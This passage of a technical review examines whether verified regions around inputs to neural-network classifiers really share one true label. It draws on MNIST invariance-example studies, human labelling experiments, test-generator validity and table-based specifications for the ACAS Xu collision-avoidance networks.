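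The same misclassified input can fit either definition, depending on the seed. Suppose a classifier outputs "3" for a badly written 5. If the seed is a neat 5 that the classifier gets right, the output has changed, so the badly written 5 is an adversarial example. If the seed is a neat 3, the output has stayed the same but the true label has changed, so it is an invariance example. A check around the neat 3 would pass despite the mistake, which a check around the neat 5 could find.

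Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built an artificial task in which the true label can change without the output changing for a whole class. Inputs are points on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere. Their classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates but was still almost 100% accurate on test data. From a point on the outer sphere, they could change the output by moving along that sphere. From a point on the inner sphere, they could not change the output this way, but they could move to the outer sphere without changing it. Someone who only looked for changed outputs around points on the inner sphere would find no mistakes. However, the spheres are 0.3 apart, so a ball of smaller radius around any input contains only one label.

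The 2018 experiments on images had no such limit on distance. Jacobsen and colleagues used a network that can run backwards, from its final layer to an image. They kept the class scores from one image, took everything else in the final layer from a second image, and ran the network backwards. The result usually looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores. This shows how little of an image the class scores depend on, but the new image can be very far from the first. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the task is trivial without a limit, because any 3 that a classifier mistakes for an 8 is an invariance example for every correctly classified 8. For cells and balls, it matters how close invariance examples can be to the original image.

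Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives an input a new true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(s) = \min\{\, d(s,x) : c(x) \neq c(s) \text{ and } x \text{ has a true label} \,\}$$

A ball around $s$ is pure exactly when its radius is below $\varepsilon^*(s)$. In the original temperature task, where "too hot" starts at 100 degrees, $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.5 for a seed at 99.5 and 10 for a seed at 90. The separation distance is the smallest $\varepsilon^*$ over all seeds.

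### Why no simple distance fits the task

Tramèr and colleagues show that, under the usual distances, a ball can't contain every harmless variation of its seed without also containing images from another class. They took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, which changed the image by a straight-line distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves an image that is still clearly a goldfinch. A ball of radius 19 around the original photograph contains both images. A classifier whose output is constant over that ball is wrong about the pineapple, and one whose output is constant only over a smaller ball may still misclassify the noisy image.

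Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, had found the same problem on MNIST. Some digits from different classes are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, whether the measure is the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes or straight-line distance. The largest change at any one pixel, which Yang and colleagues and the reliability models use, is a better measure. By that measure, a 3 and a 7 that differ at only 63 pixels are 1.0 apart, and a similar 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart, both close to the maximum.

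Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance is aligned with the oracle if, for any input $x$, every input with the same true label is closer to $x$ than every input with a different one. For all $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$c(x_1) = c(x),\; c(x_2) \neq c(x) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x_1) < d(x,x_2)$$

Otherwise the distance is misaligned. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

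Someone with an aligned distance could classify every input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. The nearest example would always be from the input's own class, so ten labelled digits would be enough to classify every image of a digit correctly. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same output and to 1 if it doesn't.

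The result only partly undermines cell-based methods, because alignment is a much stronger condition than purity. In the temperature task with no readings between 99.5 and 100.5, readings of 20 and 99 are both safe and differ by 79, while 99 and 101 have different labels and differ by 2. The distance is badly misaligned, yet every cell 0.9 wide is pure. The proof rules out a distance whose balls could cover a whole class and nothing else. It does not settle whether small enough balls are pure, which depends on the value of $\varepsilon^*$ for real images.

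### The MNIST study

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the true label changes inside these regions by altering MNIST digits and asking people what they saw. They chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to keep their output constant over large balls.

They wrote a program that moves a test image towards a digit of another class. For each test image, it takes training images with a different label and tries small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size, none of which should change the digit. It then picks the version closest to the test image and moves every pixel of the test image towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Some target classes are fixed in advance because they look more convincing. For instance, a 1 always moves towards a 7 or a 4.

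A second version of the program limits the number of changed pixels instead. It groups the pixels that differ strongly from the target into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses an image-generating network to pick the result that looks most like the new digit. This halved the number of changed pixels on average, to about 26 of 784 for the successful images. One author also altered 50 test images by hand in an editor that enforced the limits.

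The 40 human evaluators each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The stated rule for a changed label was that at least 70% of evaluators gave the image the same label and that this label differed from the original. The results were:

| Alteration | Limit | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
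| By program | 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 per pixel | 88% |
| By program | as few pixels as possible | 55% |

The 21% may not follow the 70% rule. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues describe what seem to be the same images and write that evaluators agreed on a new label for 14 of 100 and on the old label for 74, but the figure in their table is 21%. For the images with few changed pixels, they count 48 new labels, 34 old ones and 18 without agreement, which add up to 100, but the table has 55%. Tramèr and colleagues' text has 55, 34 and 18, which add up to 107. Perhaps the 21% and 55% include every image whose most common answer was a new label, a looser rule that both papers use when they test classifiers. Under the 70% rule, the figure at 0.3 is probably 14%.

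On either count, some MNIST balls of radius 0.3 contain a digit from another class. This is compatible with the smallest distance of 0.737 between differently labelled images, because that distance was measured only between MNIST images. MNIST digits are nearly white on nearly black, so two different digits almost always have a pixel that is bright in one and dark in the other. The altered digits contain grey strokes, which MNIST mostly lacks. In a more extreme case, a 3 and a 5 printed in light grey (0.6) on a darker grey (0.4) would differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, and most people could read both. The distance of 0.737 therefore reflects the way MNIST images look as well as the shapes of the digits.

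### A certified classifier that disagrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the images whose label had changed. They counted a classifier as right if it gave the new label.

At 0.3, an ordinary network was right on 33% of these images, and a network trained to resist changes of that size was right on none. At 0.4, the ordinary network was right on 51%, and another classifier, which kept the original label on 60% of test images under attack at that size, was right on 8%. The samples were small, about 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4.

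The gap between ordinary and robust networks also seems to depend on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network was right on 54% of the images with few changed pixels, while two of the robust classifiers were right on 56% and 58%. At 0.3, the ordinary network was right on none. The 2020 paper's ordinary network was right on 80% and 33%.

The most relevant result for verified cells comes from Tramèr and colleagues' test of another group's classifier. That group had proved that the classifier keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered by 0.4, the classifier matched the original test label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but it matched the label people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives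 60%, but its experiment section gives 63%.) On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

The proof was correct, but it compared outputs with the seeds' labels, which many of the altered images no longer had. The figures also fit what we would expect from an impure cell, one that contains more than one true label. People gave a new label to 37% of the images altered by the program, so a classifier that always gave the original label would match people on the other 63%. For the images altered by hand, people gave a new label to 88%, so the same classifier would match them on 12%.

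These shares come from images that people or programs designed to have a new label, so they don't measure how often a system would encounter such images.

### Why training for larger radii made it worse

Researchers usually make a classifier robust by training it on adversarial examples. They search the ball around each training image $s$ for an input that the classifier gets wrong, and train the classifier to give that input the label of $s$. If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(s)$, some inputs in the ball have a different true label, so the classifier learns wrong answers.

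Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks this way, with radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks resisted adversarial examples better but agreed less often with people about the invariance examples. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on invariance examples than the ordinary network. A network trained at radius 0.3 kept the original label on 92% of test images under attack at 0.3 but on only 7% at 0.4, so its resistance ended at about the training radius. Failures to detect real changes of digit extended beyond the training radius, since networks trained at 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

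Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain why such training doesn't harm accuracy on normal test images. Each input contains a number $x_1$, which is either −½ or ½, and a number $x_2$, which is either −1 or 1. The sign of $x_1$ is the true label. Over all inputs that could occur, $x_2$ is almost unrelated to the label. But people clean the data they collect, and in the cleaned data the sign of $x_2$ matches the label, say, 95% of the time.

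A classifier that looks only at $x_2$ is then correct about 95% of the time. No change of up to 0.99 can flip the sign of $x_2$, so the classifier is just as accurate under attack, and a verifier would prove that its output is constant in every ball of radius 0.99. But changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5 flips the true label, so every such ball contains inputs that the classifier gets wrong. No test on the cleaned data would reveal these errors.

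In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may correspond to $x_2$. Tramèr and colleagues say that this count predicts the digit 8 fairly well in the dataset and barely changes when pixels change by 0.4, but presumably has little to do with what makes an image an 8.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a cruder case in the 2019 paper. A classifier can first turn every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This hardly affects accuracy on MNIST, because most pixels are already close to black or white, and it makes the output immune to most changes smaller than 0.5. But it also erases any stroke drawn in a grey of 0.45, so if grey strokes turn a 1 into a 4, the classifier gives it the same output as the original 1.

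### The radii in the reliability models

Dong and colleagues used balls of radius 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as in the per-pixel experiments. The MNIST radius equals the smaller limit in Tramèr and colleagues' study. At that limit, 21% of the program's images and 26% of those altered by hand had changed label.

For CIFAR-10, the relevant experiment comes from Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Tramèr and colleagues describe the size of its changes as 25/255, which is 0.098. The original paper says 0.1, the same as Dong and colleagues' radius. Sharif and colleagues took 100 random test images and made two altered versions of each, both designed to fool a neural network. One version was kept as similar to the original as possible, according to an automatic score of visual similarity,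 and the other was made as different as possible. They showed the images to 99 people, split into three groups, who picked one of the ten classes for each:

| Images | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 4.45 |
| Altered by 0.1, kept similar | 79% | 3.98 |
| Altered by 0.1, made different | 36% | 3.04 |

Many of the images altered to look different clearly no longer looked like their originals, but it is less clear that they had acquired a new true label. People had to pick one of ten classes, with no option for an unrecognisable image, and their confidence fell sharply. An image that no one can identify has no true label, so it doesn't make a ball impure. The altered images also had to fool the network, so a verifier could have found a change of output in those balls.

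Sharif and colleagues' experiment on MNIST is stronger evidence that the true label can change, although it limited the number of changed pixels rather than the size of each change. A member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing on average about 35 of the 784 pixels (4.5%). People gave the original label only 3% of the time. Their confidence was 4.19, against 4.47 in the most confident group, so they seem to have been sure that they were looking at a different digit.

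Dong and colleagues' underwater study used balls of radius 0.06. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ImageNet experiment in which a change of 16/255, or about 0.063, made a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class. The underwater task has only six classes and much plainer scenes, so the same may not be possible there.

The matching radii are a good reason to doubt that the balls are pure, but they don't prove that the balls are impure. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST test images, while Dong and colleagues put their balls around images that an autoencoder had rebuilt. A ball around a slightly blurred digit contains different images from a ball around the sharp original. However, the 21% and 26% may well be too low, because the program tried only one alteration for each image and limit, and another might have succeeded where that one failed.

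The rarity of the altered images matters more. They came from a deliberate search, and a random change of the same size usually just looks like noise, so if an assessor samples points evenly from a ball, almost none will look like a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues accept that altered images like theirs may never occur in natural data. They regard the images a dataset represents as only part of all the images people could label.

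The two sides disagree about whether all "data-points" in a small cell share a label, as Zhao and colleagues assume. If "data-points" means every image a person could label, the MNIST study shows the assumption is false for some balls of radius 0.3. If it means images the system will receive, the study doesn't settle the question. A system that reads scanned forms might well receive images with grey strokes, for example where ink shows through from the back of the page. How much such images add to the pmi depends on how often they occur.

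### Smaller balls, other distances and other training

The simplest reply is to make the balls smaller. Sharif and colleagues accept that below some limit it may be impossible to make people see a different object. The usual radius in robustness tests is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10, about a third of the sizes at which these studies changed people's answers. An assessor who used these radii would be less likely than Dong and colleagues to verify a ball in which the true label changes, but would have to check more balls or leave more of the input space unchecked.

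One radius may not suit every seed. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed in the 2019 study that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and Sharif and colleagues suggest choosing a separate limit for each image. In principle, the limit for a seed $s$ is $\varepsilon^*(s)$, but finding it requires an oracle to label the images around every seed, and purity is assumed to avoid that work.

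Another option is to use a distance that is closer to human judgement. Sharif and colleagues tried the structural similarity score (SSIM), which they had also used to make their images. It is 1 for identical images. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a copy with another actor's face swapped in. Two versions of the same picture of a horse, one slightly shifted and rotated, scored only 0.36. A threshold between 0.36 and 0.89 would therefore put the different subjects in the same region but the two versions of the horse in different ones. They conclude that researchers should keep testing their measures on people.

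In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues proposed changing the training to penalise a network whenever a second classifier can predict the class from the part of the final layer that the network does not use to compute its class scores. This pushes everything relevant to the class into the scores. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they also rotated and shifted. The networks' labels matched people's more often on the invariance examples, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

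Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on invariance examples directly. They generated 500 altered MNIST digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program and had ten people label them. They tested on the images that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand:

| Training | Normal test images | Adversarial examples | Invariance examples |
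|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On adversarial examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gave a fair compromise, but no network did better than the ordinary one on invariance examples. When Rauter and colleagues replaced human labels with the program's automatic ones, the ordinary network's accuracy on normal test images fell to 7.9%. They concluded that the program doesn't determine the labels correctly.

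Better training would not change the true labels inside an impure ball. A network that learned to recognise the altered digit would fail the check for constant output, like the perfect classifier in the temperature cell.

### Whether generated test images keep their label

Software testers make a similar assumption when they generate test images for classifiers. They change a labelled seed until the classifier's output changes, then report a mistake, assuming that the true label is still the seed's. Dong and colleagues' method of enlarging a test set gets its labels the same way. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption with 220 people and five generators.

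The seeds were images of the digit 5 from MNIST and SVHN, and photographs of pizza from ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 images for each of the digit datasets and 20 for ImageNet. Two people labelled every image and could also answer that it didn't belong to the task, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed. Of the remaining images that people recognised as part of the task, these shares had kept the seed's label:

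| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | lighting and patches of pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels, by adding noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | a compressed form of the image | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | the inner layers of an image-generating network | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | a line drawing of the digit | 93% | 9% | not tested |

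The most striking result is for SVHN, where on average only 38% of the recognisable images kept their label. However, house numbers are hard to read at this size, and the two people agreed on only about three quarters of the images. The ImageNet figures are based on at most 20 images per generator.

These generators can move a long way from the seed, so the percentages don't carry over to small balls. Sinvad adds random numbers with a typical size of about 1 to the compressed form of an image, while Zhao and colleagues' cells of compressed images were only 0.100 to 0.125 wide, though in a different autoencoder. The study also shows that the assumption can make a classifier look worse than it is. Every generated image had an output other than the seed's label, so testers would count each one as a mistake, but the output may be correct if the true label has changed as well. In a cell with constant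 output, by contrast, a changed true label hides a mistake.

Keeping only realistic images doesn't help either. Riccio and Tonella ran two programs that check whether an image resembles the training data, and both accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images. People recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5.

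## The case for stating the correct outputs of each region instead of assuming one label

The methods described so far assign a seed's label to the inputs around it. An alternative is to write a specification, which lists the acceptable outputs for each region, and then prove that the classifier gives no others there. If the specification allows for a change of true label inside a region, that change no longer invalidates the proof. This works best when someone has already defined the correct output for every input, which is rare for photographs but has happened in aviation.

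### A task with a complete answer key

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it reads the distance, direction and heading of an approaching aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It then gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed a score in advance for every advisory at each listed combination of inputs and stored the scores in lookup tables. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

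The tables need about 4 GB of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that a recent flight computer has 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. The tables define the correct output here, so the true label of any listed input can be looked up with almost no computation.

The first specifications for these networks were short, and ten of them, described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), became a standard test for verifiers. Each sets a requirement on the outputs across a region of inputs. For example, the network should advise a strong right turn when the other aircraft approaches from the left (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).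 These requirements don't depend on a seed or on the assumption that nearby inputs share a label. But Julian and Kochenderfer regard them as sanity checks, and Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that ten of them are not enough to certify an aircraft system.

### Checking each box against the table

Damour and colleagues used the whole table as the specification. They cut the input space along the values listed in the table, so that every box has a table entry at each corner. For a box $l$, let $D_T(l)$ be the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners, and $D_N(l)$ the set that the network can give anywhere in the box. The network passes if

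$$D_N(l) \subseteq D_T(l)$$

If every corner of the box has "strong left", the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners have "strong left" and the others "clear of conflict", the network may output either one anywhere in the box, but nothing else.

The full input space has about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 of them, or one in 121, by fixing both aircraft's speeds and setting the time until loss of vertical separation to zero. They chose speeds they considered the worst case most of the time. The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes, where a pass means the network gives exactly the table's answer. A fast verifier took about 15 minutes per network, and two slower ones then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided.

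The published figures for how many boxes failed do not agree. Damour and colleagues report that storing the failed boxes takes about 4 kB for each of their two preferred networks, but Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB from the same study. A box takes 24 bytes, so 4 kB is about 170 failed boxes and 162 kB is 6,750, which puts the proved share for these networks between 97.8% and 99.9%. An older network design did worse. Its failed boxes took 974 kB, which is about 40,600 boxes or 13% of the total.

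The failed boxes form what Damour and colleagues call a safety net. The aircraft carries the table entries for these boxes, and a small program checks whether the current input falls into one of them. If it does, the answer comes from the table instead of the network.

Stating the correct outputs of each region is more reliable than measuring average agreement with the ACAS-Xu lookup table, because the networks make most of their mistakes in dangerous situations. When the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" 95% of the time, which is easy to learn. When they are less than 5,000 feet apart, it is "clear of conflict" only 15% of the time, and the networks agree with the table less as the aircraft get closer. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports the same weakness. One network matched the table on 97.76%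 of the states in one group, apparently those with a "clear of conflict" advisory, and on 57.44% in another, apparently those without one.

### A box with two acceptable outputs

Suppose that only distance matters and that the table has these four entries:

| Distance | Table's advisory |
|---|---|
| 8,000 ft | strong left |
| 9,000 ft | strong left |
| 10,000 ft | clear of conflict |
| 11,000 ft | clear of conflict |

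Both advisories count as correct in the box from 9,000 to 10,000 feet. A network that passes never advises a right turn or a weak left there, but it can switch between the two accepted advisories at 9,100 feet, at 9,900 feet, or several times. A check for constant output would have rejected every network that switches inside the box, including one that switches in the right place.

The neighbouring box from 8,000 to 9,000 feet accepts only "strong left" and includes its endpoint, so a network that passes there must output "strong left" at exactly 9,000 feet. Likewise, it must output "clear of conflict" at 10,000 feet. Networks that pass in every box therefore agree with the table at all four entries and can differ only in where they switch between 9,000 and 10,000 feet.

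This fails if an advisory occupies a strip only one entry wide. If 9,000 feet were the only entry with "strong left", "clear of conflict" would also be allowed in both boxes touching it, and a network that never advised a turn would pass. With three inputs, up to eight boxes meet at each entry. The proof guarantees the table's answer at an entry if one of those boxes has the same advisory at every corner.

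Whether the network is right between the entries depends on how the table fills the gaps. Julian and Kochenderfer's version of the table uses the nearest entry, so the correct switch would be at 9,500 feet. A network that switches at 9,100 would then be wrong over 40% of the box and still pass. Christensen and colleagues note that the original systems instead interpolate the costs between entries, and this can produce an advisory that neither end has:

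| Advisory | Cost at 9,000 ft | Cost at 10,000 ft | Cost halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| clear of conflict | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| weak left | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Halfway between the entries, the interpolated table advises "weak left". A network that copied it perfectly would fail the check.

The proof shows that the output belongs to the set $S$ of outputs allowed in the box. Let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that the reference authority accepts for an input $x$. The network is right throughout the box if

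$$S \subseteq A(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

If every input has one correct label, this condition is label purity, the third premise of the original argument. If $S$ contains two outputs, the condition requires both to be acceptable everywhere in the box. That is still an assumption, but the people responsible for the system can examine and approve it before anyone trains a network, whereas approving a cell does not make it pure.

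There are good reasons to accept any advisory that the ACAS Xu table gives at a corner of the box. If costs change gradually, two advisories have about the same cost near the point where the table switches between them, so picking the wrong one does little harm. However, Damour and colleagues found places where the costs jump sharply, for example from 0 to 15,000 at short range. In a box that contains such a jump, an advisory that has a low cost at one corner might be dangerous at another. Larger boxes also tend to have more advisories at their corners, and any network would pass on a box that has all five.

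Sometimes one output is acceptable for two true labels. In *DeepSafe* (2017), Gopinath, Katz and colleagues give the example of a car that classifies traffic lights. It must never classify green as red or red as green, but classifying green as yellow may be tolerable. If yellow lights must always be classified as yellow, then "yellow" is acceptable for every input in a region that contains both green and yellow lights. A proof that the output is always "yellow" is therefore enough, even though the region is impure. Allowing both "green" and "yellow" there would be a mistake, because the car could then classify a yellow light as green.

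### Rounding the input to the nearest entry

Christensen and colleagues avoid the question of what happens inside a box by checking only the table entries. They ran every entry from two simplified public systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents, through the networks and stored the entries that the networks got wrong. On average, the networks were right on 99.65% of the entries for turns, leaving about 7,500 to store, and on 97.77% of those for climbs and descents, leaving about 810,000. The complete systems take up 4.76 MiB for turns and 222.83 MiB for climbs and descents.

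In operation, the system rounds each input to the nearest table entry before it looks up or computes the answer, so it always agrees with the table at the entries themselves. Between entries, each input gets the advisory of the nearest one. Rounding therefore brings back the purity assumption, because it treats all inputs that round to the same entry as having the same correct answer. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the table's grid and that rounding departs from the original systems' interpolation. They leave a guarantee for inputs between entries to future work.

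### Specifying what must never happen

Julian and Kochenderfer decided what the network may do by looking at the consequences. They divided the inputs of the two public systems, which they had built, into 653,600 cells for the vertical system and 74.1 million for the horizontal one. A verifier found every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then assumed that the network might give any of those advisories anywhere in the cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this step to check whether an encounter could ever end in a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

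The vertical networks matched the table's advisory 94.9% of the time, but Julian and Kochenderfer still proved that no near mid-air collision was possible if the other aircraft flew level and the pilot responded within set limits. The proof still worked when they loosened the limits on the pilot's acceleration by 5 ft/s², but not by 6 ft/s². So a network whose output differs from its reference in about one case in 20 may still be safe, and counting those differences would overstate the danger.

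This proof doesn't need a true label for any cell, so impurity doesn't matter. It relies on assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to respond three seconds late, the vertical networks could keep reversing their advice until a collision was possible. Preventing a second reversal fixed this. For the horizontal system, they could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. The system may still be safe in that case, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

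*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a network designed so that it cannot give an advisory that the specification forbids for the current input. In the paper's collision-avoidance experiment, this design did not reduce accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

### Asking people what should stay the same

No table gives the right answer for every photograph, but people can say which changes to a photograph affect their decisions. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this into a requirement that a change to an image shouldn't affect the classifier's decisions if it doesn't affect people's.

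Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each image showed a car. They altered some of the images in one of eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise. They scored the size of each change from 0 to 1 with a formula designed to match how people perceive image quality. For each kind of change, they found the score at which people's performance dropped significantly. With frost on ImageNet photographs, people stayed as accurate as before up to a score of 0.84 and kept giving the same answers up to 0.91.

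These limits lead to two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** the classifier must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. Checking this takes true labels.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the classifier must keep its answers as often as it does under the very smallest changes. This takes no labels.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation with three photographs and six brightened copies. The classifier ResNet50 correctly labeled one third of the originals and one third of the copies, so it met the correctness-preservation requirement. It kept its answer on all three of the least changed copies but on only five of the six overall, so it failed the prediction-preservation requirement. Neither requirement ensures that a classifier is accurate. Correctness-preservation only rules out a drop in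 accuracy, so a classifier that is wrong two thirds of the time can meet it.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was strict. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.5 points. To pass, that limit had to be zero or less, so a classifier whose accuracy didn't drop at all would fail about 95% of the time.

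The human limits are better evidence for purity than a fixed radius in pixel values, because people looked at the changed images and simple distances match human judgement poorly. However, the limits describe average performance, so a few images could change their true label without people's overall accuracy falling noticeably. Hu and colleagues also drew the changes at random, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had searched for the changes to MNIST digits that were most likely to create a new label. The limits also don't carry over to other datasets. For frost, the accuracy limit is 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

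### Letting labelled data choose the regions

Gopinath and colleagues used labelled data to find regions where a single label is plausible. Their program groups nearby inputs into clusters and keeps splitting the clusters until all the inputs in each one have the same label. It then defines a ball around each cluster's centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre. Gopinath and colleagues assume that every input in the ball has the cluster's label. This is still an assumption of label purity, but it is based on many labelled inputs instead of one seed. They ignore sparse clusters, where the assumption is weakest.

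They tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks. About 2.66 million labelled inputs gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member, and they ran a verifier on the 40 densest:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Network always gives the cluster's label | 18 |
| Some wrong advisories ruled out, others undecided | 9 |
| Network gives another advisory somewhere | 6 |
| Nothing decided in 12 hours | 3 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

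Experts on the system confirmed that the 18 proved clusters were safe. On MNIST, none of the ten densest clusters passed.

The proofs cover much less of each cluster than the count suggests. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters using straight-line distance, but their verifier could only handle distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate. With five inputs and the same radius, the region it checked has only about 5% of the volume of the straight-line ball. They acknowledge that the proofs hold only for that region.

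The paper also confuses outputs with true labels at an important point. It concludes that its assumption about true labels holds once the verifier has shown that the network gives the cluster's label throughout the region. The proof can't show that, because the verifier has no access to true labels. A later passage correctly warns that the cluster and the network could agree and both be wrong if the training data is not representative. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses the same kind of regions as specifications for parts of larger systems, and states as a hypothesis that all inputs in a region share a true label.

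### How standards word the difference

Standards bodies treat stability as a property in its own right. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), a standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, has separate headings for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A draft of the next part defines stability, without reference to a true label, as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

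EASA, the European aviation regulator, sets out its guidance on machine learning in a concept paper. According to Christensen and colleagues, the second issue of that paper requires developers to show that a network is stable and robust, and to verify it against its requirements. A proof of constant output helps to show stability and robustness, but verifying the network against its requirements needs a specification. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every table entry provides this verification, because the table is the specification.

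EASA has put a third issue of the guidance out for consultation, and EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference, still listed it as "proposed". According to Christensen and colleagues, the objective on checking the trained network against its requirements carries over almost word for word.

### Tasks without an answer key

Hu and colleagues state the main objection to specifications, which is that people use machine learning because they can't write down clear requirements. For example, there is no table of correct answers for road scenes or sentences. ACAS Xu is an exception because its table existed before anyone trained a network, and the networks are used only to save memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* describes saving memory by compressing the table into graphs of yes-or-no tests instead.

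A specification doesn't have to be complete. The traffic-light rule leaves a lot open, but it rules out the mistakes most likely to kill someone. It is harder to describe the region where the rule applies. "The other aircraft is within 5,000 feet" is a simple condition on one input of ACAS Xu, but "the image shows a green light" is a condition on thousands of pixels, and anyone who could write it down precisely would have little need for a classifier. Partial specifications are therefore most useful for systems that work with measurements such as distance, speed or temperature.

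For images, limits based on human perception can fill some of the gap. But they work only for changes that vary by degree, such as the amount of frost, and Hu and colleagues dropped 14 of their 45 safety-related changes because those changes don't. Text has the same problem, because rewording a sentence or adding "not" isn't a change that can be increased gradually until people start to disagree about the meaning.

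A specification that states an output for every region can still be wrong. The ACAS Xu tables balance the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, using a model of how aircraft move. If that model is poor, a network that matches the tables perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Damour and colleagues rely on the fact that aviation authorities have accepted the tables as a standard. They also compare the network-based system with the original in simulated encounters to test whether matching the tables was the right requirement.

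## Whether a gap in the data shows a gap between the classes

The ACAS Xu tables give a correct advisory for every listed input. Most tasks come with only a labelled dataset, so an assessor who wants pure cells has to infer the separation distance from its points. Zhao and colleagues take the smallest distance between differently labelled points and make their cells slightly narrower than that. Whether this is safe depends on whether the distance measured in the sample also holds for inputs outside it.

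### Why the measured distance is too large

Call the smallest distance between differently labelled points in a sample of $n$ points $D_n$, and the true separation distance $\delta$. The true distance is the smallest over all pairs of inputs that can occur. Every pair in the sample is one of those pairs, so if the labels are correct,

$$D_n \ge \delta$$

More data can lower $D_n$ or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Any error in the estimate therefore makes it too large, which is unsafe because it leads to cells that are too large.

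Wrong labels are the exception, because one photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can bring $D_n$ below $\delta$. Yang and colleagues removed a few images before measuring for this reason. But removing images because they are suspiciously close to another class raises $D_n$. If both labels in a removed pair were correct, the assessor has discarded the best evidence of where the classes meet.

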